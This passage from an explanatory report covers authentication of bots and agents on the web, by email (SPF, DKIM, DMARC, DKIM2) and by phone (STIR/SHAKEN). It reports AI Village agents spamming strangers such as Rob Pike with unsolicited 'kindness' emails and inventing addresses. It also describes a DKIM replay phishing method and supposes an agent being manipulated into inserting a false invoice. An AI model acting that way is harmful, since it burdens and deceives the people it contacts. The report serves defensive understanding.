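2. It picks a second random number, say 8, to hide the first. It computes 8³ = 512, which leaves 17 after division by 33, and then 4 × 17 = 68, which leaves 2. It sends the issuer only the 2.
3. The issuer confirms that the visitor qualifies, for instance because they are logged in, and signs the 2. Since 2⁷ = 128 leaves 29, it sends back 29.
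4. The browser removes the 8 by finding the number that leaves 29 when multiplied by 8. That number is 16, since 8 × 16 = 128. The token is the pair 4 and 16.
5. The browser presents the pair to a shop. The shop computes 16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4, so the issuer must have signed this token.
6. The shop looks for 4 in its record of spent nullifiers. If 4 isn't there, the shop admits the visitor and adds it. Anyone who presents the same token again fails this step.

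The issuer has seen only 2 and 29, so it can't tell which request a token came from, even if the shop later shows it the token. A browser with the token 5 and 14 would have sent the same 2 and received the same 29 if it had hidden the 5 with 28 instead of 8. More computing power wouldn't help, because every token fits every request equally well. In practice the nullifier is a random string of 32 bytes, so two visitors won't pick the same one by chance.

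### One pizza customer behind a shared agent

Cloudflare's example is an agent that orders a pizza for its user. A person might make five clicks at ten-second intervals, while the agent can send all five requests in a second. Like the ticket seller that dealt with Errand, a pizzeria that blocks a shared agent platform because of one attacker also blocks the platform's legitimate users. Cloudflare's Hashed User ID can tell apart customers who log in, but tokens would also work for customers without an account.

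Under Cloudflare's proposal, each user logs in to the platform and can then obtain a fixed number of tokens, for example 100 an hour. Each request to the pizzeria uses one token. A prankster who tries to place 50,000 fake orders runs out after 100, and the other customers' tokens still work. The platform has a reason to enforce the limit, because the issuer could stop trusting a platform that allowed too many tokens. However, the tokens hide the customer only from the pizzeria. If the agent runs on the platform's servers, the platform can still see every page the agent opens.

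Single-use tokens have practical drawbacks. Issuing a thousand of them takes about 500 kilobytes of messages. The pizzeria also can't cancel the prankster's remaining tokens, because it doesn't know which ones they are.

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), a newer scheme, replaces many tokens with one credential that has a hidden counter. In Cloudflare's demonstration, the credential works like a voucher for three slices of pizza.

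1. The pizzeria's server issues a credential with three credits.
2. To fetch the menu, the agent presents the credential's nullifier and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that enough credit remains without revealing how much.
3. The server checks the proof and the nullifier, then returns a new credential with a new nullifier and one credit fewer. It can do the subtraction without seeing the counter.

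If the counter were visible, the server could give one visitor an unusual balance, such as 7,391, and recognize them by it next time. The server can also deduct more credits for a suspicious request, or cut a visitor off by not returning a new credential. The drawback is that the agent can't open several pages at once, because it must wait for each new credential before sending the next request.

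By Cloudflare's measurements, a server needs about 2.7 seconds to sign 1,000 blind RSA tokens, but a quarter of a millisecond to issue an ACT credential good for 1,000 uses. Checking an ACT credential takes longer, at 1.8 milliseconds per use compared with 0.04 for a blind RSA token.

### Endorsements and credentials

With ACT, the server that checks a credential needs the same secret key as the server that issued it. A VPN provider and a shoe shop that have never dealt with each other can't share that key, so PACT works in two stages. First, an "Anchor", such as the VPN provider, issues endorsements that other sites can check. Then a "Moderator", usually the shop itself, accepts an endorsement and issues its own credential in return.

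Suppose Lena pays for a VPN and visits the shoe shop for the first time. Her browser already has endorsements that it collected when she logged in to the VPN provider's site. It presents one to the shop and proves that it came from one of the Anchors the shop trusts, without revealing which. The shop blocks any second use of that endorsement and gives her browser a credential with a starting allowance. On later visits, the shop learns only whether her allowance is above a threshold, and it can raise or lower the allowance depending on how she behaves.

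PACT hides the Anchor from the shop because, if the Anchor were a dating site, a shop that could see it would learn that Lena has an account there. But a shop that doesn't know the Anchor can't give someone with a paid subscription a larger starting allowance than someone with a free email account. Mozilla concedes that the allowance has to suit the weakest Anchor on the shop's list.

An agent can present its user's credential. The site then can't tell from the credential whether the user or the agent sent the request, according to *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), the specification that grew out of PACT. If the agent misbehaves, that counts against the user's allowance. This arrangement would suit a site that only wants to limit volume, but it wouldn't satisfy Amazon, which wants to know when Comet's assistant is shopping.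 It also fits poorly with Cloudflare's announcement, which promised tokens that prove "a human is in the loop". Claburn (2026), in *Cloudflare teams up with big browsers*, noted that "personhood" in the announcement seems to extend to software acting for a person.

Alternatively, agents could use Anchors of their own, perhaps run by their operators, and sites could then treat them differently from people.

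### Naming the operator or hiding it

A Web Bot Auth signature identifies the platform that sent the agent, and a PACT credential shows that the visitor is within the pizzeria's limit. The pizzeria could use both, first checking the signature to confirm that the request comes from a platform it accepts, then using the credential to limit the customer behind it. If the platform has 10,000 customers, the signature reveals little about any one of them. But a hobbyist's signature already points to one person, so the credential wouldn't make that person any more anonymous.

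*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes using anonymous credentials instead of signatures, even for crawlers. The IETF's working group on bot authentication discussed this rival proposal in July. A bot's operator registers with an Anchor, which might require the operator to have a registered company or pay $100. A site learns which Anchor vouches for the bot but not which bot it is, so it can limit each bot's requests but can't block a particular one.

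Rescorla and Barnes consider this an advantage because sites would find it harder to discriminate. Consumer Reports' price-checking bot, for example, would be indistinguishable from the Anchor's other bots. But the shop could still show all those bots a different price from the one it shows people. Sites also couldn't keep lists of allowed and forbidden bots or audit what a particular bot had done. A publisher that has licensed its articles to one AI company and not to another needs such a list, so signatures suit it better.

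### Who issues tokens, and who has none

The main objection to PACT is that a few large companies could end up deciding who counts as a legitimate visitor, and the people they refuse would have no appeal. Search Engine Journal's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* pointed out that the announcement didn't explain who would issue the tokens. rud.is (2026), a blog whose author works on internet-wide measurement, accepts most of the cryptography but calls the choice of issuers "the whole ballgame".

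Mozilla replies that any website could become an Anchor, each Moderator would choose which Anchors to trust, and each site would choose its Moderator. A shop could accept endorsements from a local library, though a small shop will probably accept whatever list its content delivery network supplies. Mozilla itself warns that cautious sites may trust only a few Anchors and so create a new gatekeeper. To help sites judge unfamiliar Anchors, it proposes to give them a combined score for each one, calculated from encrypted reports. Bot operators would also prefer a short list because, as Rescorla and Barnes write, a small number of Anchors would be the simplest way to make a bot's credentials work on most sites.

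rud.is also expects tokens to become compulsory without anyone deciding that they should. Take the shop from the previous section, with 990,000 visits from people and 10,000 from unwanted agents, and suppose none of the agents have tokens. If 10% of the people's visits come with tokens, about 1% of the remaining traffic is unwanted, and the shop has little reason to treat it harshly. If 99% come with tokens, half of the remaining traffic is unwanted, and the shop could refuse all of it and lose only 1% of its human visits. That 1% might include Tor users and people with old computers or unusual browsers. RSS readers and the Internet Archive's crawler could be refused as well.

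Mozilla answers that a visitor without an endorsement could still earn a credential by solving a CAPTCHA or logging in, as today. But sites wouldn't have to keep offering those options, and CAPTCHAs are becoming less useful as agents learn to pass them. rud.is calls for an explicit promise that sites will never penalize visitors for lacking a token. For now, Apple's absence offers some protection. According to TechRadar's *Web browsers and Cloudflare team up to authenticate human traffic*, Chrome, Firefox and Edge have about 77% of the browser market, so a shop that required PACT would turn away everyone who uses Safari.

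The developers have a better answer on unusual devices. Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, depend on device attestation, in which hardware proves that it is running approved software. Google proposed a similar system for the whole web, Web Environment Integrity, but abandoned it in 2023. Mozilla rejects this approach because it lets manufacturers decide which devices and programs may use the web. Under PACT, someone with a home-built Linux computer could get an endorsement through an ordinary email account. Their browser would still have to support PACT, which would exclude very old browsers.

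rud.is doubts that this can last, because people will sell tokens. Suppose each endorsement allows 100 requests an hour and an attacker wants to send a million. If the cheapest Anchor on the site's list is a VPN that costs $5 a month and gives each subscriber one endorsement, the attacker needs 10,000 subscriptions, or $50,000 a month. If the list also includes an email service whose accounts sell for ten cents, the attack costs $1,000. Sites could drop the email service, but each time they do so, people who have nothing better lose their way in. rud.is predicts that the industry will eventually turn to attested hardware, because it is hard to fake in bulk.

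### Drafts and a test in Edge

As of December 2026, PACT is a set of draft specifications that websites can't yet enable. In their June announcement, the companies committed to developing a protocol and submitting it for standardization, but gave no release date.

Most of the design dates from a workshop at Cloudflare's London office in May. Schlesinger (2026) reported that the participants' first priority was reducing friction for users, and that they wanted the design to cover software including AI agents in browsers. The IETF then opened a mailing list for MoLE but did not form a working group. The architecture draft of July 6, by engineers from Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, is an individual submission that expires on January 7, 2027. A companion draft, *MoLE Protocols* (2026), defines two kinds of endorsement and three kinds of credential, and a third, *MoLE HTTP Transport* (2026),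 specifies how browsers and sites exchange them.

Mozilla says that many details are still open and that the whole system needs a rigorous security analysis. Rescorla and Barnes have already found a possible flaw in one of the endorsement methods. Its nullifier doesn't seem to depend on the Moderator, so a bot that used the same endorsement at two sites would leave the same number at both.

The closest thing to a public trial is in Edge Canary, the test version of Microsoft's browser. Prosopo's *Private Access Control Tokens (PACT)* (2026) describes an Edge Canary setting called "Automatic Verification", reported in August, which lets someone who has solved a CAPTCHA on one participating site skip it on another. The setting follows the same idea as PACT, but the report Prosopo cites doesn't mention PACT by name.

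## Email sender authentication: the AI Village messages

On Christmas Day 2025 an AI agent emailed Rob Pike, one of the creators of the programming language Go, to thank him for his work. The agent's address was claude-opus-4.5@agentvillage.org, and the email ended with a notice that he was dealing with an AI system. Pike hadn't asked for the message and responded with a furious post on the social network Bluesky.

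The agent was one of ten in AI Village, a public experiment run by the nonprofit Sage. The project's own account, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), includes the agents' instructions from December 22, which were to do as many acts of kindness as they could that week. An act counted only if the person confirmed that they appreciated it. Several agents began emailing strangers.

Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed how the agent emailed Pike from the experiment's published logs. The agent found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his code changes on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. It then wrote the message on the ordinary Gmail web page, using a tool that imitates a keyboard and mouse. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, explained that each agent has its own account with Google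 Workspace, Google's mail and office service for organizations.

AI Digest says the agents sent "hundreds" of emails that week. On the first day, the agent that later wrote to Pike sent 11 and another sent 24. It is hard to give a more exact total because an AI model wrote the project's summary, which warns of possible errors and mostly counts "acts" rather than emails. Over two weeks in November, the agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists. Most reached nobody because the agents had made up the addresses.

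Other recipients complained too. The programmer Dan Abramov asked the agent to tell the whole village that spamming people isn't kindness, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, wrote only "Stop." On December 26 Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first, and soon extended the ban to comments and code proposals on GitHub. The rule is only an instruction in the agents' prompt. Willison at first thought Sage should have disabled the accounts instead, but then realized an agent with a browser could open a free webmail account elsewhere.

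The sender's address was real, and Pike's mail server could probably confirm that the owner of agentvillage.org had authorized the message. Mail servers use three checks for this, called SPF, DKIM and DMARC. For example, suppose an agent sends a similar thank-you note from agent@village.example to dana@inbox.example.

### SPF: which servers may send for a domain

With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The list is a TXT record, a line of text that DNS stores under the domain's name. The record for village.example might look like this:

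`v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.0/24 -all`

The record permits mail from the 256 addresses that begin with 192.0.2, and "-all" means that mail from any other address should fail. Many owners write "~all" instead to ask receivers to treat such mail as suspicious.

1. A server at 192.0.2.25 connects to Dana's mail server and gives agent@village.example as the envelope address.
2. Dana's server looks up the SPF record for village.example.
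3. The address 192.0.2.25 is in the permitted range, so the message passes.

An organization that uses Google Workspace normally has `include:_spf.google.com` in its SPF record, which refers to Google's list of mail servers. Those servers also send mail for Google's other customers, so an SPF check can't distinguish one customer from another. The receiver relies on Google to stop a customer from using somebody else's domain.

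SPF also has a more basic gap, because it checks the envelope address, which Dana normally doesn't see. A forger can use an envelope address at his own domain, pass SPF, and write anything he likes in the From line.

### DKIM: what the signature covers

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), published in 2007, adds a signature to the message itself. The agent doesn't need a key for this, because the mail server signs whatever leaves through it. The server adds a header like this one, in which the dots stand for long strings of characters:

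```
DKIM-Signature: v=1; a=rsa-sha256; d=village.example; s=dec25;
  h=from:to:subject:date; bh=...; b=...
```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `a` | The signature algorithm, here RSA |
| `d` | The domain that signs |
| `s` | The selector, a label that tells the receiver which of the domain's keys to use |
| `h` | The headers that the signature covers |
| `bh` | A hash of the message's body |
| `b` | The signature |

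Dana's server checks it in three steps.

1. It combines the selector and the domain into the name dec25._domainkey.village.example and gets the public key from DNS.
2. It hashes the body it received and compares the result with `bh`.
3. It puts together the headers listed in `h` and the DKIM-Signature header itself, leaving out the value of `b`, and checks the signature with the public key.

The signer chooses which headers a DKIM signature covers, but the signature never covers the envelope, which contains the address the server delivers the message to. The To line can be signed, but it doesn't have to match the envelope, since people who receive blind copies aren't named in the To line. A server can therefore receive a correctly signed message with no evidence in the signed part that its user was meant to get it. *DKIM2* (Gondwana, Clayton and Chuang, 2025) lists this among the problems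 that frustrate mail operators.

A valid DKIM signature can come from any domain, including a spammer's, and that domain need not be the one in the From line.

### DMARC: matching the domains

DMARC connects the two checks to the From address that Dana sees. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) defines the current version. Dana's server proceeds as follows.

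1. It takes the domain from the From line, village.example.
2. It looks for a TXT record at _dmarc.village.example and finds `v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@village.example`. If it found no record there or at a parent domain, DMARC wouldn't apply.
3. It notes which domains passed SPF and DKIM.
4. It compares each of them with the From domain. One match is enough for the message to pass.

By default, a "relaxed" match is enough, so mail.village.example matches village.example because both belong to the same organization. The owner can instead require a "strict" match, in which the two names must be identical.

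The next table shows the result for four messages. Mallory, who owns mallory.example, sends two of them.

| Message | Domain that passes SPF | Domain that passes DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's note | village.example | village.example | Pass |
| The agent's note, sent through a mailing company with the village's key | mailer.example | village.example | Pass |
| Mallory's forgery, with the agent's address in the From line | mallory.example | mallory.example | Fail |
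| Mallory's spam, with her own address in the From line | mallory.example | mallory.example | Pass |

Relaxed matching carries a risk for companies that hire an outside service to run their agents. If a company lets the service sign mail for agents.company.example, the service could send a message from ceo@company.example, sign it with the subdomain's key and pass DMARC, because both names belong to company.example. Strict matching for both SPF and DKIM prevents this, but Herr and Levine report that nearly all domain owners have found relaxed matching sufficient.

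### What happens when a message fails

The `p` tag in the DMARC record shows how the domain's owner regards mail that fails the DMARC check. With `p=none` the owner expresses no preference, with `p=quarantine` the owner considers the mail suspicious, and with `p=reject` the owner considers the use of the domain invalid. A receiver that follows these preferences might put Mallory's forgery in the spam folder under `p=quarantine` and refuse it under `p=reject`.

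The receiver decides what to do with a message that fails authentication. Herr and Levine say receivers must not reject a message only because the policy is "reject", since legitimate mail sometimes fails too. A receiver with no other evidence should treat the message as if the policy were "quarantine". Herr and Levine concede that few receivers take such precautions and doubt that their advice will change this.

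The "rua" entry gives the address where receivers are supposed to send the domain's owner a summary, at least once a day, of all mail that used the domain, including mail that failed authentication. A company may discover from these reports that one of its departments has connected an agent to an unauthorized mail service.

The IETF published this version of DMARC in May 2026, and with it moved DMARC onto its standards track for the first time. The basic check is the same as before, but some details have changed:

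- To find out which part of a name belongs to one organization, receivers used to consult a list of endings like ".co.uk", under which different owners can register names. They now search DNS directly. For a long name, the receiver removes parts from the left and looks for a DMARC record at each step, with at most eight lookups.
- A new setting, "np", gives a policy for subdomains that don't exist. The owner of village.example can ask receivers to reject mail from an invented address like help@support-agent.village.example even while the policy for real subdomains is still "none".
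- A setting that applied the policy to only a percentage of messages is gone, and owners can instead mark the whole policy as a test.

Herr and Levine also advise against `p=reject` for domains whose users might post to mailing lists, because lists often break both SPF and DKIM. An operator whose agents have their own domain and don't post to lists can use `p=reject` more safely.

### An authenticated message can still be unwanted

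The note to Dana passes all three checks, but she may still be as annoyed as Pike was. Herr and Levine state that a pass doesn't guarantee that delivery would be "safe or desirable". A pass shows only that the domain's owner authorized its use.

DMARC also doesn't check the part of the address before the @ sign, so it treats claude-opus-4.5@agentvillage.org, gpt-5.2@agentvillage.org and an address belonging to one of Sage's staff as the same sender. Google's login normally ties each account to its own address, so the right agent probably did write to Pike, but his server would have had to rely on Google for that.

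The display name, which mail programs show next to the address or instead of it, is even less reliable. Pike's message carried the name "Claude Opus 4.5 Model". Willison saw comments from people who were outraged that Anthropic would send such emails, although Anthropic had nothing to do with the experiment. The domain correctly pointed to AI Village, but readers relied on the display name. DMARC doesn't cover attacks through the display name, so an agent running on another company's model could call itself Claude and still pass the DMARC check.

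Still, the correct address let Abramov and van Rossum answer the agents, and the project's organizers changed the rules within days. Anyone who wanted no more mail from the village could also block agentvillage.org. If the address had been forged, the complaints would have gone to somebody else.

emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam*, which treats the episode as a lesson for the email industry, emphasizes that nobody had prompted the agent to send emails. The organizers had set a goal and given the agents accounts, and the agents chose email as the means. Authentication had no bearing on that choice. A domain owner authorizes servers and keys in advance, so whatever an agent decides to send through them is authorized too.

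### Three kinds of address for an agent

AI Village gave its agents addresses at its own domain. An agent can also use a mailbox service built for agents, or send mail from its user's account. Mail sent in any of these three ways can pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC, but the receiver learns something different in each case.

| How the agent sends | Example address | What a pass establishes | What the receiver can block |
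|---|---|---|---|
| From the operator's domain | agent@village.example | The operator's domain authorized the message | This agent's address or the operator's whole domain |
| From a mailbox service | shoefinder@agentmail.to | The service authorized the message | This address or all the service's customers |
| From the user's account | dana@gmail.com | Gmail authorized the message | Dana, including what she writes herself |

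An operator's own domain gives the receiver the clearest information, at least if the domain is familiar. Mail from a new domain is more likely to land in the spam folder, even if it passes every check.

AgentMail is one of the services that rent mailboxes to agents. A developer can create an address with a short software command, without setting up a mail server or going through a sign-up page made for people. Addresses end in agentmail.to unless the customer connects their own domain. A receiver can infer from the shared ending that an agent probably wrote the message, which it can't infer from a Gmail signature. But as with Errand's shared web signature, a receiver that blocks agentmail.to because of one spammer also blocks the other customers who use that domain. Customers who connect their own domain avoid this, but receivers can then no longer tell from the address that the sender is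 probably an agent.

When an agent sends email from its user's account, authentication can't distinguish the agent's messages from the user's. Gmail signs both with the same key and sends both from the same servers, and the From address is the user's. Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, noted a sharp increase in promotional emails that he believes come from prompts like this: find 500 writers and video makers, write each a customized email about my project and send it from my account. He recognizes these emails by their style, especially the obvious effort to connect the project to the recipient's work. He may well be right, but he can't confirm it from the emails' authentication.

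The mail provider knows somewhat more. If the agent sends through Gmail's interface for other software, Google can see which app the user authorized, but ordinary scheduling and sales programs use the same interface, so this alone doesn't identify an agent. An agent that clicks through the Gmail page, as those in AI Village did, looks to Google much as Comet's assistant looks to Amazon.

### No header for mail written by an agent

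No adopted email standard has a field that marks a message as the work of an AI agent. The closest is the Auto-Submitted header, which the IETF defined in 2004, mainly to prevent endless loops of automatic replies. Its value "auto-generated" indicates that a program produced the message without a person. That description fits the note to Pike and a nightly report from a backup program equally well.

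If an operator added this header, its server could include it in the DKIM signature. The receiver could then verify that the operator's domain had made the declaration. But a missing header wouldn't show that a person sent the message, because when an agent types into a webmail page, the webmail service adds the same headers as it would for a person.

Operators may also refuse to use a label that would get their agents blocked, as Perplexity did with Comet. AI Village put its notice in the text of the message, where a person can read it but a filter has to interpret it. A receiver that wants no AI-written mail has to judge the prose, so it will sometimes reject mail from people who write stiffly or who used AI only to correct the grammar. A label's definition would also have to cover mail written partly by AI, since a message that an agent drafts and a person reads and sends isn't clearly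 the work of either.

### Rules for bulk senders

Large mailbox providers have extra requirements for bulk senders. Google and Yahoo began enforcing theirs in February 2024, and Microsoft followed in May 2025 for its consumer mailboxes, such as outlook.com and hotmail.com.

| | Gmail | Yahoo | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a bulk sender | About 5,000 messages a day or more to personal Gmail accounts | No published number | More than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer mailboxes |
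| Authentication | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
| Unsubscribing from marketing mail | One click | One click | A working link, as a recommendation |
| Spam complaints | Below 0.3% | Below 0.3% | No published limit |

A DMARC policy of `p=none` is enough for all three, but the message must pass the DMARC check. Gmail counts all mail from a domain and its subdomains toward its threshold, and senders below that threshold need only SPF or DKIM.

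If AI Village's agents sent 300 emails over the five days, they averaged 60 a day, or 1.2% of Gmail's threshold even if every recipient used Gmail. Anyone who wants to send more can spread the mail over many domains. For example, an agent with 200 domains that sends 25 messages a day from each sends 5,000 in total, while each domain stays at 0.5% of the threshold. At $10 a year per domain, this costs $2,000 a year.

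The agents don't need to buy domains if they send from users' own accounts. Google lets a personal Gmail account send about 500 messages a day, so one account could send the campaign Sloan describes in a day. Ten users' accounts could send about 5,000 messages a day. All would pass authentication, because Google maintains the records for gmail.com.

For a mailbox service, however, Gmail counts all customers' mail together if they share the service's domain. A thousand customers who each send five messages a day to Gmail users make the service a bulk sender. At those 5,000 messages a day, 15 complaints bring it to the 0.3% limit. One careless customer could cause all 15, so the service has a good reason to supervise its customers.

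The complaint limit makes less sense for a small sender. One complaint about 60 messages is a rate of 1.7%, so a provider can't tell from one day's figures whether the sender is a spammer or one recipient was irritable. The requirement to offer an unsubscribe link is also designed for mailing lists. An agent that writes to each stranger once, with a different text each time, has no list to remove anyone from. Varying the text also makes a campaign harder for filters to recognize, because they can't just look for many copies of the same message.

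AI Village's rule against emailing people first limits such agents more than the bulk-sender rules do. But it depends on operators adopting it voluntarily, and mailbox providers can't easily enforce it because people also have good reasons to write to strangers.

### Why forwarding breaks SPF

Suppose Dana also has an address from her old university, dana@alumni.example, which forwards everything to inbox.example. The agent sends its note there.

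1. The university's server receives the note from 192.0.2.25, and it passes SPF.
2. The university's server passes it on to inbox.example from its own address, 198.51.100.7.
3. Dana's server looks up the SPF record for village.example, doesn't find 198.51.100.7 in it, and the note fails SPF.

The university could replace the envelope address with one of its own. The note would then pass SPF for alumni.example, but that pass wouldn't count toward DMARC because the domain doesn't match the one in the From line.

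The DKIM signature still works if the university forwards the note unchanged, because the signature doesn't depend on which server delivers it. Herr and Levine therefore require domains with `p=reject` to sign their mail and not rely on SPF alone. A signed message can still go undelivered if the domain's SPF record ends in "-all", because some receivers reject a message as soon as SPF fails, before they receive the part with the signature.

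Mailing lists cause more trouble because many add a tag to the subject line or a footer to the text, which invalidates the DKIM signature as well. If a member's domain has `p=reject`, other members' servers may refuse that member's messages. The list's software may treat these refusals as evidence that the other members' addresses no longer work and unsubscribe those members. Most lists now avoid the problem by putting their own address in the From line, so that DMARC checks the list's domain instead of the author's.

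### The Google-signed phishing messages of April 2025

A DKIM signature can survive forwarding, which makes replay attacks possible. *DKIM Replay Problem Statement* (Chuang, Crocker and colleagues, 2023) defines a replay attack as one in which someone who has received a signed message sends it on to other people with the original signature intact. A copied web signature can let an impostor send new requests, but a DKIM replay attacker has to reuse the message itself, so they need a reputable domain to sign the text they want to send.

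In April 2025, attackers got Google to sign a false legal notice. TechRadar's *Beware, hackers can apparently now send phishing emails from “no-reply@google.com”* and Abnormal AI, an email security company, describe the method.

1. The attackers registered a domain and created a Google account with an address that began "me@". They probably chose this because Gmail shows "to me" above messages addressed to its user.
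2. They registered an app with Google and entered their phishing text as the app's name. It claimed that Google had received a subpoena and gave a link.
3. They gave the app access to their own account. Google automatically sent them a security alert that contained the app's name, and signed it.
4. They forwarded the alert to their victims without changing the signed parts. According to Slavin, in *Phishers abuse Google sites and DKIM replay to send fake emails*, it went through Outlook and then a mail server that the attackers had set up.

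The victims received a message that Gmail displayed as signed by accounts.google.com. It came from somebody else's server, so SPF couldn't link it to Google, but it passed DMARC, which needs only one match, because the DKIM signature matched. Daily Security Review's *Google Confirms Sophisticated Phishing Attack Targeting Gmail Users* reported that Gmail placed the message in the same thread as genuine security alerts. The link led to a fake support page on Google Sites, where anyone can publish, so the web address looked official too. The real alert, about access to an unfamiliar "me@" address, was at the bottom of the message.

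Google said it had introduced protections against this method. It can restrict what people enter as an app's name, but the weakness in DKIM remains for any other service that sends automatic messages containing text from outsiders.

Agents that answer email are services of this kind. An attacker could write to an agent, persuade it to include a false invoice in its answer, and then send copies of the answer to a million people. Every copy would carry the signature of the operator's domain. Neither a limit of a hundred messages a day nor AI Village's rule would prevent this, because the agent sends only one message, and sends it to someone who wrote to it first.

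### DKIM2

In DKIM2, a planned successor to DKIM, each server that passes a message on adds a signature covering the delivery's time, envelope sender and envelope recipient (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026, *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*). The signatures form a chain in which each new signer must belong to the recipient domain named in the previous signature.

If the attackers repeated their trick under DKIM2, it would go differently.

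1. Google signs the alert and records the attackers' "me@" address as the recipient.
2. The attackers send the alert to Dana unchanged. Her server sees that the signature names another recipient, so the message fails the full check.
3. The attackers try again and add a signature of their own that names Dana. The chain is now complete, but it shows that the message reached her through the attackers' domain.

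Dana's server can then judge that domain by its past behavior. A large provider can also notice when thousands of its users receive copies of the same original message through an intermediary. Legitimate mailing lists also send many copies, so DKIM2 requires them to add an "exploded" flag. Many copies without the flag suggest a replay. If the flag is present, the receiver knows which domain claims to have made the copies. DKIM2 makes replay harder but doesn't rule it out, because a small server that receives only one copy can't detect the duplication, and an attacker can buy a new domain for each campaign.

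DKIM2 also helps honest forwarders. Any server that changes a message must include a "recipe" for undoing the change. For example, a mailing list that adds "[Go users]" to a subject line records the original subject. The receiver restores that subject, checks the author's signature against the restored message and can see what the list changed.

By default, DKIM2 still lets a subdomain sign for an address at its parent domain, so the company with an outside agent service would have to publish the setting "f=strict" to prevent it. The DKIM2 specification describes this default as unfortunate but necessary to avoid disrupting existing practice. DKIM2 is stricter than DMARC about sibling domains, though, and a key for agents.company.example could no longer be used to sign for an address at news.company.example.

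None of this would have kept the agent's thank-you note out of Pike's inbox. The note came from the domain in its From line and went to its intended recipient, and DKIM2 would have confirmed both.

DKIM2 is still a draft in the IETF's working group. The ninth revision appeared on November 1, 2026 and expires on May 5, 2027. CaptainDNS's *DKIM2* reported in July that the work was about seven months behind schedule, but that three independent programs could check each other's signatures. As of August, the major mailbox providers didn't support it, according to PowerDMARC's *DKIM2 Explained*. Domain owners don't have to prepare anything, since the keys they publish for DKIM will also work for DKIM2.

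## Phone caller authentication: the New Hampshire robocall of 2024

The holder of a phone number has no key to sign calls with, unlike the owner of an email domain, who can sign their own mail. The caller's phone company signs the number instead, so the signature is only as reliable as that company's knowledge of its customer.

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's told them to save their vote for the November election. The caller ID showed the number of someone who had nothing to do with the calls, yet a phone company, Lingo Telecom, had signed many of the calls at the highest of three attestation levels.

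### From the consultant to Lingo Telecom

The political consultant Steve Kramer ordered the calls. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), he wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favorite word of Biden's. A street magician made the recording for $150 with voice-cloning software from Eleven Labs.

Kramer wanted to display a New Hampshire number because he thought people there would be more likely to answer. He also wanted the number to belong to someone in the campaign to write in Biden, who wasn't on the ballot, and he found one in public election filings. Fortune (2024) identified its owner as Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. She was urging people to vote in the primary that the recording told them to skip. Sullivan reported that caller ID showed her spouse's name, because the phone account was in that name. Phone companies in the United States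 normally look up a caller's name from the number, so a call with a false number can also display a real person's name.

The calls reached the phone network in three steps.

1. Kramer sent the recording, a list of voters and Sullivan's number to Voice Broadcasting, which plays recorded messages to lists of people. With his permission, the company added a last sentence that told voters to call Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls.
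2. Voice Broadcasting placed the calls with the equipment of Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership.
3. Life handed the calls to phone companies, including Lingo, which put them on the public network.

Life counted 9,581 calls, the last at 7:12 p.m. Kramer had asked for the calls to start at 6:15. If they did, Life's equipment placed about 168 a minute. Lingo carried 3,978 of the calls, according to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024). Shortly before the FCC released the notice, Lingo told the agency that it had actually carried 13,235, which is more than Life's total. The FCC didn't use the new figure because it had no time to check it.

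The calls played the same recording to every voter, so no AI agent took part. But a conversational AI voice agent also needs a phone company to put its calls on the network, and that company signs them the same way.

### How Lingo signed a call

STIR/SHAKEN is short for two sets of technical standards, "Secure Telephone Identity Revisited" and "Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs". With some exceptions, U.S. phone companies have had to use it on the internet-based parts of their networks since June 30, 2021. To follow one of Lingo's calls, we'll use invented numbers, 603-555-0142 for Sullivan and 603-555-0187 for the voter.

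1. Life's equipment asks Lingo to connect a call to the voter and gives Sullivan's number as the caller's.
2. Lingo chooses an attestation level, A, B or C, to show how much it knows about the caller.
3. Lingo's software puts the level, both numbers and the time into a token and signs it with Lingo's private key.
4. Lingo attaches the token to the message that sets up the call. The message may pass through several other phone companies on its way to the voter's.
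5. The voter's phone company fetches Lingo's certificate from an address given in the token. It confirms that an approved authority issued the certificate, and uses the public key in it to check the signature.
6. It compares the two numbers with those of the call, and the time with its own clock. A token more than about a minute old normally fails.

The main part of the token would look like this:

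```
{"attest":"A",
 "dest":{"tn":["16035550187"]},
 "iat":1705878900,
 "orig":{"tn":"16035550142"},
 "origid":"123e4567-e89b-12d3-a456-426655440000"}
```

The third line gives the time of signing, 6:15 p.m. in New Hampshire. The last line is a code that Lingo can use to find out where the call entered its network. The token is signed but not encrypted, so every phone company along the way can read it. The FCC's documents incorrectly describe it as encrypted.

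The token contains the voter's number and the time, so someone who copies it can't use it to call anyone else, or to call the same voter an hour later. A DKIM signature on an email, by contrast, doesn't cover the delivery address, so attackers could send Google's signed alert to new victims.

The certificate shows which phone company signed the call. An industry body called the Governance Authority sets the rules for certificates, and 11 approved authorities issue them. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) lists three requirements for getting one: a current filing with the FCC, an industry company number, and a statement that the company uses STIR/SHAKEN or has a program against illegal robocalls. Nobody has to evaluate whether the applicant is a legitimate business, so a certificate is weak evidence that its holder chooses attestation levels carefully.

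### Levels A, B and C

The technical standard defines the three levels by what the signing company knows.

| Level | What the signing company states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call on the network, can identify its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number | A clinic calls from a number that its phone company assigned to it |
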